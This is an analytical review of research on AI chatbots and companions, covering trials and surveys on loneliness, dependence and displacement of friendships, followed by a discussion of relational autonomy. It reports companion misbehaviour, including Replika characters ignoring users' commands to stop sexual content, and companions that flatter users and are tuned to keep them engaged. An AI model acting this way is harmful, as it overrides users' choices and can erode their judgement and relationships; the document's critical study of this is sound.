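People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who spent it discussing policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy were better off and those who discussed their feelings were about the same. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had, without directly harming them. But the comparison with the one-session group was not randomised. Participants also filled in the final questionnaires shortly after their last conversation, so some of the gap may reflect a passing mood.

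A similar gap did close in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most asked for advice on a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but two to three weeks later there was no difference between them.

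At the follow-up, 76% of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed a hobby. The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in wellbeing than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

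These are self-reports, and the researchers filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it. Still, if the woman's chatbot had told her to call the man, there is a fair chance she would have.

Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika users with people who played word games and used no chatbot. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ in social health, loneliness or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. This fits the other results, but it is weaker evidence of no effect. They randomised 183 people and analysed 155, and a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. It could have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one Kirk and colleagues could reliably detect.

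One difference in the Replika trial was that Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect after one and two weeks, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 among the word-game players. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire for contact with other people, which would be encouraging. But the questions were only about whether people wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment, and they could have wanted these from Replika.

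Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were no different. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement or these users credited the chatbot with one that hadn't happened.

De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students who used a companion designed for wellness ended with better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not use it. They also became less lonely and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the gain could have come from taking part in a programme meant to help. Still, the trial suggests that what a companion is designed to do may matter more than whether people talk to one.

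### Heavy use

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial that people most often cite as evidence that chatbots make users lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

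Across the groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers could not rule out other causes of either change, such as holidays or the season.

People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

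However, participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't correct for that. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out. How lonely people were at the start was by far the best predictor of how lonely they were at the end. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour a day and others to five minutes, or cap the use of people who already talk for hours.

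The randomised parts of the trial gave less clear results. In the March 2025 version, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the advantage faded among those who talked longest. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, yet less dependent on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics made people rely on the chatbot more, but their trial compared these topics with policy debates rather than free choice. People who choose their own topics may talk about whatever is bothering them that day, which may encourage more dependence than a daily prompt about gratitude does.

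### Harm, lack of benefit and differences between users

None of these trials shows that talking to a chatbot for a few weeks left the average person worse off than not talking to one. Two findings come closest to randomised evidence of harm. Friendliness and emotional topics led more people to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and emotional topics left people in slightly worse emotional health than policy debates did. Both effects are small and come from comparing one chatbot with another. The link between heavy use and loneliness would be more serious if it were causal, but the MIT and OpenAI trial cannot establish whether it is.

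A lack of benefit is much better supported. Friendliness did not improve health over a month, and personal advice improved wellbeing no more than a chat about hobbies did. Whether that counts as a loss depends on what people would have done with the time. Little is lost if ten minutes a day replaces scrolling, but the UBC students who texted Sam gave up an alternative that worked.

The results about attachment depend heavily on how much people use the chatbot and what they discuss with it, both of which a company can influence. They probably also depend on the person, though the trials have done little to show who is at risk. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference between more vulnerable Replika users, who were lonelier or had more mental health problems, and the rest in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their relationships, but the vulnerable group had only 31 people. In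 the advice trial, between 6% and 8% of participants were noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up, but the rate was about the same whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. Some people get worse in any few weeks, so a user's decline after talking to a chatbot is not, on its own, evidence that the chatbot caused it.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots and wellbeing, says that dependence and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but that the extent to which chatbots cause them across a population has not yet been measured. The trials were unlikely to measure the worst cases. Luettgau and colleagues say they studied a single, structured conversation with members of the general public, rather than the intensive or crisis-driven use that has caused the most alarm, partly because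 testing such use could put participants at risk.

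## What happens to human relationships over months and years of use?

Trials lasting three or four weeks found little or no average change in people's social lives, but friendships can take much longer to fade. Suppose the woman in the opening case used to call a friend when she was worried about the man, and now tells the chatbot instead. The friend would hear from her a little less each month, and it might be months before either of them noticed.

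Some researchers have followed users for a year to look for changes like this. They couldn't assign people to use an AI companion for a year, so they studied people who had chosen to, and those people may have differed from everyone else before they started.

### Four explanations for one correlation

Displacement happens when people spend less time with others, or become less willing to, because an AI takes their place. Time with a companion may replace time with friends, or someone used to a partner who never sulks may start to find friends hard work. But loneliness could also come first, leading people to use companions and stay as lonely as they would have been anyway. Both could happen at once, which would produce the loop of attachment and withdrawal that Kirk and colleagues feared. Or a shy person could practice by talking to a companion first and to people later.

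| Explanation | What happens first | What happens if people cut down |
|---|---|---|
| Companions displace human contact | Use rises, then contact falls | Contact recovers, if the friendships have survived |
| Lonely people turn to companions | Loneliness rises, then use rises | Contact stays the same, and some people miss the comfort |
| Both | Each rises after the other | Contact partly recovers, but the original loneliness remains |
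| Companions are practice for human contact | Use rises, then contact rises | Contact stays up if the person has learned something |

An event such as a break-up or a move to a new city could also increase both loneliness and companion use without either affecting the other.

A one-time survey cannot distinguish between the first three explanations, because they all predict that people who rely on companions will be lonelier than people who don't. It could also miss the benefits of practice if shy people took it before they had gained any.

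### Confiding in a chatbot and feeling worse

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2026), by Yutong Zhang and her colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also has the limits of a single survey. It covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

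People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used it equally intensively. The gap was 0.48 points on what seems, from the paper's averages, to be a seven-point scale. It was larger among people who felt they could be more open with the chatbots. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.66 among people who were one standard deviation more open than average, and almost no gap among those who were one standard deviation less open.

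This result about openness is based on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason. When the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of the relationship, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

The chat histories also suggest that people who confided a lot may have scored low on wellbeing because they were already distressed, not because they confided in a chatbot. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". It may be true, but the study cannot establish it because it compared different people at one time.

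People with fewer close ties were somewhat more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Having few friends mattered just as much to these users' wellbeing as to other users', which is not what one would expect if companions made up for missing friends. Among people who used it intensively for any purpose, the link between friends and wellbeing was weaker. The researchers take this as a sign that heavy use may reduce what people get from their friends. However, the same coefficients imply that heavy use went with higher wellbeing mostly among people who had few friends, as one would expect if it were helping them. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large Japanese study found that companion use went with higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people, which fits this more favorable interpretation.

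### Which comes first?

Researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly to learn whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or follows it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this over 12 months with more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. There were four surveys, and 979 people completed all of them (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, so the study is about ordinary adults more than devoted users.

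People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and increased use predicted increased isolation at the next survey. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop between isolation and chatbot use.

But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with one question, and their broader measure of social connection showed only half of the loop. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a person's sense of connection is too stable for a few months of chatbot use to change it. That is plausible, though answers to a single question also vary more by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

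The researchers also checked whether some outside events could explain the link between chatbot use and social connection. Break-ups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link.

### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed their *Nature Human Behaviour* paper with *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. The survey measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, and how openly they talked to them.

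All three tended to persist. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be doing so a year later, with a coefficient of 0.43, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to the others. Another 108 people, about a quarter of those who came back, had stopped. Intensive users were less likely to stop, but people who had come mainly for companionship were as likely to stop as anyone else.

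To connect use with wellbeing, Zhang and colleagues multiplied two links. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity at the start scored 0.42 higher a year later, in a model that looked at intensity alone. Each standard deviation of later intensity went with wellbeing 0.08 lower, after adjusting for wellbeing and intensity at the start. The product is

$$0.42 \times (-0.08) \approx -0.03$$

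The indirect association between early use and later wellbeing through continued use was −0.02 for openness. It was also −0.02 for companionship when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions. By a rough calculation from the published spread of answers, an association of 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.04 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale. A person's wellbeing a year earlier predicted their later wellbeing far better, with a coefficient of 0.75.

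An average that small could mean that everybody loses almost nothing, or that one user in ten loses 0.3 standard deviations and the rest lose nothing.

### How much of the link runs through human contact?

In the second survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked how much time people had spent with others in person during the past week. People who used chatbots more intensively had spent less time with others, and people who had spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives another indirect association, of −0.02. The results for companionship and openness were almost identical.

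In Zhang and colleagues' study, time spent with people accounts for a little under a third of the association between later intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing. The total association is about −0.08, of which roughly −0.02 runs through time spent with people and −0.06 does not. The researchers still conclude that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower wellbeing, because the remaining part was no longer statistically significant. But its confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.01, so it could be zero or much larger than the part explained by contact. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining part was −0.11 and was significant.

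The timing is a bigger problem, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. If a man became depressed in the eighth month, stopped going out and talked to Character.AI all evening, he would fit the displacement model even though his depression came first. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, adjusting for how people felt at the start cannot correct for this.

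The first survey did not ask how much time participants spent with people, so the researchers cannot tell whether anyone's contact with other people fell. Someone who had always seen few people would look the same in the data as someone who had dropped their friends. The model also did not include a path from early wellbeing to later chatbot use, so it did not test whether unhappy people turned to chatbots more.

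Zhang and colleagues tried to address part of this by estimating people's use between the two surveys, taking averages of the early and late figures with different weights. The association between use and wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to early use. This could be because the effects of use are short-lived, or because some unhappy people had recently started using chatbots more.

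Only 37% of the original participants completed the second survey, mostly because the others had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 participants and the second only the 439 who returned, so the difference doesn't show how much individuals' satisfaction changed.

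### Changing whom people turn to

AI companions could begin to displace friends before people see those friends any less, if people change whom they turn to when something goes wrong. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this often happens without a decision. Someone asks a chatbot to help word an email to a colleague, mentions how angry they are, and gets a kind answer. They hadn't expected a chatbot to be good at this, so they think more highly of it and go to it sooner next time. Shi and colleagues compare this to confiding in a workmate, where one good conversation leads to another and the person stops considering other confidants.

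Their main evidence comes from the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. At the start and the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. Among those free to choose their topics, the changes were 9.5% and 5.4%. People assigned to non-personal topics barely changed. (Shi and colleagues do not say whether these are percentages or percentage points.)

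The trial randomly assigned the topics, so it gives better evidence of cause than either year-long study. But it measured what people said they would prefer, not whom they later called. It is also weak evidence about support that people get without seeking it, because the largest change was in the group that researchers had told to talk about personal matters every day. The people assigned non-personal topics, whose conversations most resembled ordinary work with a chatbot, hardly changed.

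The Character.AI users provide better evidence for drift. Intensive use at the start predicted more use for companionship a year later, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how people had first used the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. The proportion who described the chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner stayed below 4%, so most of the drift was towards something more like friendship.

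Someone who would otherwise have told nobody about their troubles may be better off telling a chatbot. But people become close by confiding in each other, and when someone stops calling a friend to talk, the friend loses something too. Zhang and colleagues point out that if AI companions displace human contact, people who have never used one would also have less company.

### Which users fare better

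Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, studied 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method, to group participants by their overall pattern of answers about how useful, enriching and companionable they found the AI, how far they thought it had feelings, and how much they felt it was part of themselves.

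The table lists the five groups from most to least attached. Relatedness is how close and cared for people felt through the AI. Both scores run from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
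| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, and those who treated the AI most like an object were the loneliest. This seems to contradict the Character.AI survey, but that survey compared people who wanted companionship with people who mostly wanted entertainment, whereas everyone in this sample used AI socially.

The groups accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks infer that an AI can meet someone's need for closeness in the moment without curing their wider isolation. Some of the contrast comes from the questions, since people who say they feel in tune with an AI will almost inevitably say it makes them feel close to someone. The intimate-bonded group contained only about 30 people, who gave almost perfect scores for both usefulness and enrichment, so some of them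 may rate everything highly. A single survey also can't rule out that contented people find it easier to enjoy a companion.

Time spent with the AI did not clearly predict loneliness in this sample. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes similarly found in a survey of 404 regular companion users that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. How long someone uses a companion is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to whether they are in trouble.

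### Practising for a real conversation

Dunn, whose year-long study raised the concern about loneliness, has also found that chatbots can help people talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, she and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The chatbot's optimism did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently. Dunn thinks the main benefit of preparing was working out how to begin.

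The woman in the opening case could have used the same chatbot to rehearse a conversation on any of the forty evenings. The experiment shows that what people do with a chatbot can matter as much as how long they spend with it. A study that records only hours would not distinguish her nightly reassurance from a rehearsal. But the experiment tested help with only one conversation, so it does not show that people who practise for months end up with more friends or better relationships.

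### What a better study would need

The simplest approach is to ask users whether a companion has replaced their friends, and *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* relies on such self-reports. But to answer accurately, users would have to know how they would otherwise have spent the time. The woman might sincerely say that she would have been asleep.

It is better to follow people from before they start using a companion, because their later lives can then be compared with their earlier ones. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues attempted something like this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). Their main conclusion is the title of HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026). However, people often start using a companion because something has just changed in their lives, and that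 change may itself cause their later distress.

Without a comparison group, researchers would probably also mistake older trends for effects of companions. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed recordings from more than 2,000 people who carried devices that captured short samples of sound during the day. She estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, or 28% in total, before the current generation of chatbots existed. Such recorders would also measure contact with people better than a question about the past week.

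Researchers should measure companion use, human contact and wellbeing at three or more points in time to see whether contact fell after use rose and before wellbeing declined. Even then, something unmeasured could be causing the changes in all three. Researchers can address this by changing how much a randomly chosen group uses companions, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media when they paid people to spend less time on it.

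Suppose researchers paid a random half of a companion's regular users to cut down for three months. If the paid group used it 30 minutes a day less than the others and spent 12 minutes a day more with people, each minute of use would have been displacing

$$\frac{12}{30} = 0.4$$

minutes of human contact, provided that the payments affected contact only by reducing use. If they spent the half hour watching videos instead, the figure would be zero, and companions would not be displacing anyone. If they saw people less than before, the companion had probably been helping them socialise. The researchers would have to watch for distress, since some users would be giving up something they relied on.

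Such a trial would have to be very large to detect effects on wellbeing as small as those in the Character.AI study. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, it would need about 17,000 people in each group, or about 7,600 if the researchers adjusted for participants' initial wellbeing. A company with millions of users could recruit that many. Outside researchers would find it much harder, and they can rarely see what users and chatbots say to each other. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team that has turned to court documents for this reason. Those documents describe in detail how relationships with chatbots developed, but they cover only relationships that ended in a lawsuit.

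## What is relational autonomy, and can a comforting companion undermine it?

Suppose a large trial found that AI companions displace friends, but that the people who lost touch with their friends were content with the exchange. They would report no loss in mood or life satisfaction. One might still doubt that they were running their own lives, especially if the companion had helped make them content.

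A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when the motives, reasons and values they act on are their own. Theorists of relational autonomy agree that relationships help to form, sustain or undermine autonomy, but disagree about how. They would also disagree about whether a contented, isolated user is autonomous.

### What makes a choice one's own

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the current debate to work by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s. They pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Roughly, someone acts autonomously if they endorse the desire they act on. By this test, the woman in the opening case is autonomous on nights when she is glad to have the chatbot, but not on nights when she opens it while wishing she could leave it alone.

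A hypnotist could implant both a desire and the victim's endorsement of it, so endorsing a desire is not enough to make it one's own. John Christman therefore adds the condition that a desire is someone's own only if they would not feel alienated from it after thinking through how they came to have it. For someone who uses an AI companion, that history may include years of talking to a system that a company trained to please its users.

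Feminist philosophers at first distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to celebrate the self-made man who needs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes how they later revised it, and Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) became a standard reference for the new approach. Supporters of relational autonomy argue that people learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends, and that someone can value depending on others without being any less self-governing.

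Causal accounts of relational autonomy hold that relationships help or hinder the abilities that make someone autonomous, such as reflecting on what they want. Constitutive accounts hold that some social condition is part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds can differ in autonomy. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) discusses Marina Oshana's example of two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one of them lives in a society where she could leave. Oshana considers the woman who cannot leave less autonomous because, on her view, autonomy requires actual power over the important matters in one's life.

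Theorists also disagree about whether autonomy depends on what a person chooses. On procedural accounts, any choice can be autonomous if the person reflected on it in the right way. Marilyn Friedman allows that a woman could autonomously stay with an abusive partner if this reflected what she cared about most, though Friedman thinks coercion makes such choices a less reliable guide to what she cares about. On strongly substantive accounts, some choices cannot be autonomous however carefully the person made them. Susan Babbitt, for instance, ties autonomy to people's objective interests. Weakly substantive accounts don't restrict what a person chooses but require certain attitudes toward oneself. Carolyn McLeod, for example, thinks autonomy requires justified self-trust, so people who overestimate their own competence can fall short.

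Many of these philosophers test their theories on Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She willingly wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as unimportant. She seems to pass Frankfurt's test for autonomy. Andrea Westlund thinks the wife lacks a readiness to answer for herself. Westlund holds that autonomous people are disposed to consider and respond to other people's criticisms of their reasons, even if the criticisms don't persuade them. If someone asked the Deferential Wife why she always gives way, she would probably give her husband's reasons.

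### A contented user

Imagine Tom, who is 45 and has talked to the same AI companion most evenings for two years. It agrees with nearly everything he says. He used to see four friends regularly, but he began turning down their invitations, and they stopped sending them. He is not unhappy, and he has thought about all this. He knows that the companion is software, has read the criticisms of such products, and has concluded that he prefers it to people, who tire him.

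Tom's position is in one respect the reverse of the Deferential Wife's, because the companion defers to him. A theory that rules out choosing subservience therefore does not obviously apply to his case. The woman in the opening case is more like the Deferential Wife, since she lets the chatbot's reading of the man replace her own judgement.

Tom's preference may be adaptive, meaning he has fitted it to what he can get. Jon Elster's classic example is the fox who finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he never wanted them. Elster doesn't count this as learning, because it happens unconsciously and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Martha Nussbaum describes a graver case, of working women in India who stayed with violent husbands because they had come to see the violence as part of a woman's lot.

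Whether Tom's preference is adaptive depends on the order of events. If his friends drifted away before he decided that people were tiring, he resembles the fox. If they were still ringing him when he decided, he doesn't, because he could still have had their company. Even if his preference is adaptive, theorists disagree about whether he holds it autonomously. Some treat adaptive preferences as the clearest examples of failed autonomy, while Friedman and Khader think they can be autonomous.

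| What autonomy requires | Verdict on Tom | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing one's own desires (Frankfurt) | Autonomous | He often wishes he didn't want to open the app |
| Not being alienated from how the desires arose (Christman) | Probably autonomous | He would feel used if he saw how the company had tuned the companion to keep him |
| Justified self-trust (McLeod) | Doubtful, because nobody has tested his judgement for two years | His judgement proves sound when other people can check it |
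| Readiness to answer critics (Westlund) | Open | His sister asks why he no longer sees anyone, and he either engages with the question or avoids it |
| Choices that serve one's objective interests (Babbitt) | Not autonomous, if everyone needs friends | A good argument that some people live well without them |
| Actual power and real options (Oshana) | Open | He finds out whether he could still rebuild a social life |

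Only Frankfurt's test depends solely on what Tom wants and endorses now. The others depend on facts about his past, his circumstances or how he would behave if questioned, and he could be wrong about any of these even if he sincerely says he is satisfied.

Under Westlund's test, Tom may be as self-governing as his sister if he explains to her why friendship wears him out and considers what she says, even if he doesn't change his mind. If he ends the call and asks the companion to confirm that she was being unfair, he probably isn't. Critics object that the test is too easy to pass, since people who have thoroughly absorbed a bad idea can often defend it with confidence. A companion could make this problem worse, because Tom may have spent two years rehearsing his defence with one that praised every version of it.

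### Agreement and the skills of compromise

A companion could reduce a user's autonomy by never challenging their reasons, by letting their ability to compromise weaken, by leaving them with fewer people to turn to, or by making them depend on a company that can change the companion at will. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what would make a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. They look for minimum standards that such relationships should not violate, based on four values that apply to relationships between people: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They argue that if everyone around us always agreed with us, we would stop asking where we might be wrong. Because an assistant talks like a person, users may also believe that it judged their view and could have disagreed.

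In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeing replies made people more certain that they were in the right. That supports part of this argument, but the experiments covered only a single sitting. Nobody has tested whether months of agreement make people less willing to answer a critic, as Westlund's account would require. That willingness could survive without practice, and a user with argumentative friends would still get plenty of it.

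Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who likes not having to deal with a partner's family or friends and says, "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." A self-made man might understand autonomy this way. Diana Meyers instead holds that autonomy depends on skills, including working out what one wants and acting on it. Most of what people want involves other people, so someone who can't bargain, apologise or put up with a refusal will get less of it. Manzini and colleagues worry that users will get used to companions that give them only as much friction as they find comfortable, and will then expect the same from people.

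*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) makes the worry more specific. If users can reset a companion to its state before a quarrel, they never need to learn how to make up after one. Companions that stay friendly whatever the user says, or that tolerate abuse, might also teach habits that fail with people. Knox and colleagues present these links as hypotheses for others to test, and they are still conjecture. The nearest evidence is anecdotal and mixed, such as the account of the woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who had become worse at comforting people but more patient with them.

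Most of the direct threats to autonomy that Knox and colleagues describe come from companions that demand too much of users, rather than from companions that agree too readily. One of the four traits whose causes and effects they map in detail is the lack of a natural end to the relationship. They quote a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer log in, and had avoided talking to it for a day as a result. Knox and colleagues suggest that users who cannot give up such a commitment lose some of their ability to choose their own goals. They also criticise companies that serve only a user's immediate desires, comparing this to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit.

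Under their definition, harm is fairly easy to find. A companion harms its user if the user ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man whose life has improved since he got a companion could therefore still count as harmed if it makes him feel guilty and a better one would not have. This standard is useful for designers, but it does not settle whether the man should give up the companion he has.

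### Fewer people to turn to

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that some companions keep people from the closeness they came for. They borrow from the theorist Lauren Berlant, who called an attachment "cruel optimism" when it promises happiness but stands in the way of it. A lonely person becomes attached to a companion, but the companion has no needs of its own, so the user never gets to look after anyone. The company also has total control over how the companion behaves. As the user stops practising the skills that human friendship requires, friends become harder to make.

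Muldoon and Parke add an economic argument they call the engagement-wellbeing paradox. A company that sells relief from loneliness can profit when the loneliness continues. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earned about three US cents per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At those rates, someone who chats for three hours a day would bring in about $33 a year without advertising and $164 with it.

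They say that they are describing a feature of the products, not the experience of particular people, and that these dynamics do not affect every user. They also exclude general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers have different incentives. Within those limits, the argument about incentives is plausible. The claim that companions close off human relationships depends on the evidence of displacement discussed earlier, which is suggestive but can't establish that companions are the cause. An attachment is also cruel in Berlant's sense only if it blocks something the person could otherwise have had. Attachment to a companion might be cruel for Tom, whose friends used to ring, but it would not be for someone who had nobody to ring and no way of meeting anyone.

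Some of the evidence Muldoon and Parke cite is relevant to autonomy without relying on any theory of loneliness. A study of Google Play reviews found roughly 800 reports of Replika characters introducing unsolicited sexual content and ignoring commands to stop. A product that ignores a user's clear refusal fails to respect their choice on any account of autonomy.

### Who can rewrite the companion

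Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that philosophers have neglected who controls the relationship. In an ordinary friendship, what each friend says and does comes from that friend. No outsider can rewrite how either behaves, or replace one of them while the friendship continues. A relationship with an AI companion meets none of these conditions. In 2023, Replika's maker removed sexual role-play from the app. Users returned to a companion they had known for months and found it cold and distant, though the conversation was formally the same.

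Other relationships also involve a third party. Parents set a nanny's hours and duties, but they can't change her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else. A company that runs a companion can change its temperament overnight while keeping the same name, face and chat history.

The company can change how the companion behaves, and the user has no way to hold the company to account within the relationship. Lange calls this unilateral relationship revision power. A user can confront a friend who turns dismissive, but if a companion does, the user can confront only the companion, which did not make the change. When the companion says it will always be there, nobody in the conversation has made a promise, and nobody in the conversation can apologise for an update. The user confides in the companion, but people at the company decide how it will treat those confessions.

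Lange thinks there is a weighty reason not to design a companion that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while the company keeps this power, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. Telling users they are talking to a product does not remove the problem, just as a financial adviser who has spent months encouraging a client to rely on her can't cancel her obligations with a line in the contract. Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to general chatbots if their makers foresee that people will use them as companions and allow it.

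Of the four routes, this one has the strongest factual basis, because companies clearly have this power and have used it. Whether it makes users less autonomous is a philosophical question, and Lange's own complaint is that the company encourages expectations it cannot honour. If Tom understood the risk and accepted it, he would still pass Frankfurt's test. On Oshana's account, the company's ability to alter the main relationship in his life without asking him would count against his autonomy.

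Lange notes that the problem would not arise for a companion that users ran on their own computers and fully controlled. But if Tom moved his companion to his own computer, it would still agree with him. And if a company ran a companion that often argued with him, the company could still rewrite it. Protecting users from the company and protecting them from too much agreement are therefore separate tasks.

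### Confidence, dependence and paternalism

Theories of relational autonomy also offer one of the better arguments for companions. McLeod describes a woman called Anna who miscarries at six weeks. The people around her tell her it was a blessing in disguise, and because nobody takes her grief seriously, she begins to doubt her own feelings. McLeod thinks this loss of self-trust reduces her autonomy. Paul Benson describes a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as an illness until she no longer believes she is fit to run her life. A companion that listened to either woman and took her seriously could help restore the confidence in herself that other people had damaged.

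So the validation that might weaken Tom's judgement could strengthen Anna's. The effect depends on what each of them needs to hear and what they do afterwards. Anna's feelings were reasonable, and with more confidence in them she might speak up to her family. Dunn's experiment on preparing for difficult conversations shows that a chatbot can help someone in their dealings with other people. Confidence that lasts only as long as the chat is much weaker evidence of autonomy.

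Defenders of companions can also point out that dependence is part of every close relationship. Theorists of relational autonomy would largely agree, since they have criticized the ideal of self-sufficiency for decades. Manzini and colleagues accept that people often depend on each other emotionally, and not always equally. They place attachment to an assistant on a spectrum that starts with something like a child's love for a toy. They become concerned when users find it very hard to part with the assistant, because someone could then exploit the attachment to change what those users believe or do. They also think the imbalance is greater than between people, since an assistant has nothing to lose from a user's anger or disappointment, whereas a husband who manipulates his wife risks losing her respect.

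Khader raises a more troubling problem for constitutive accounts. The usual objection to overriding people's choices for their own good is that it violates their autonomy. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, people who live in bad conditions are less autonomous by definition, so the objection is weaker in their case. Forcing new options on them could even count as increasing their autonomy.

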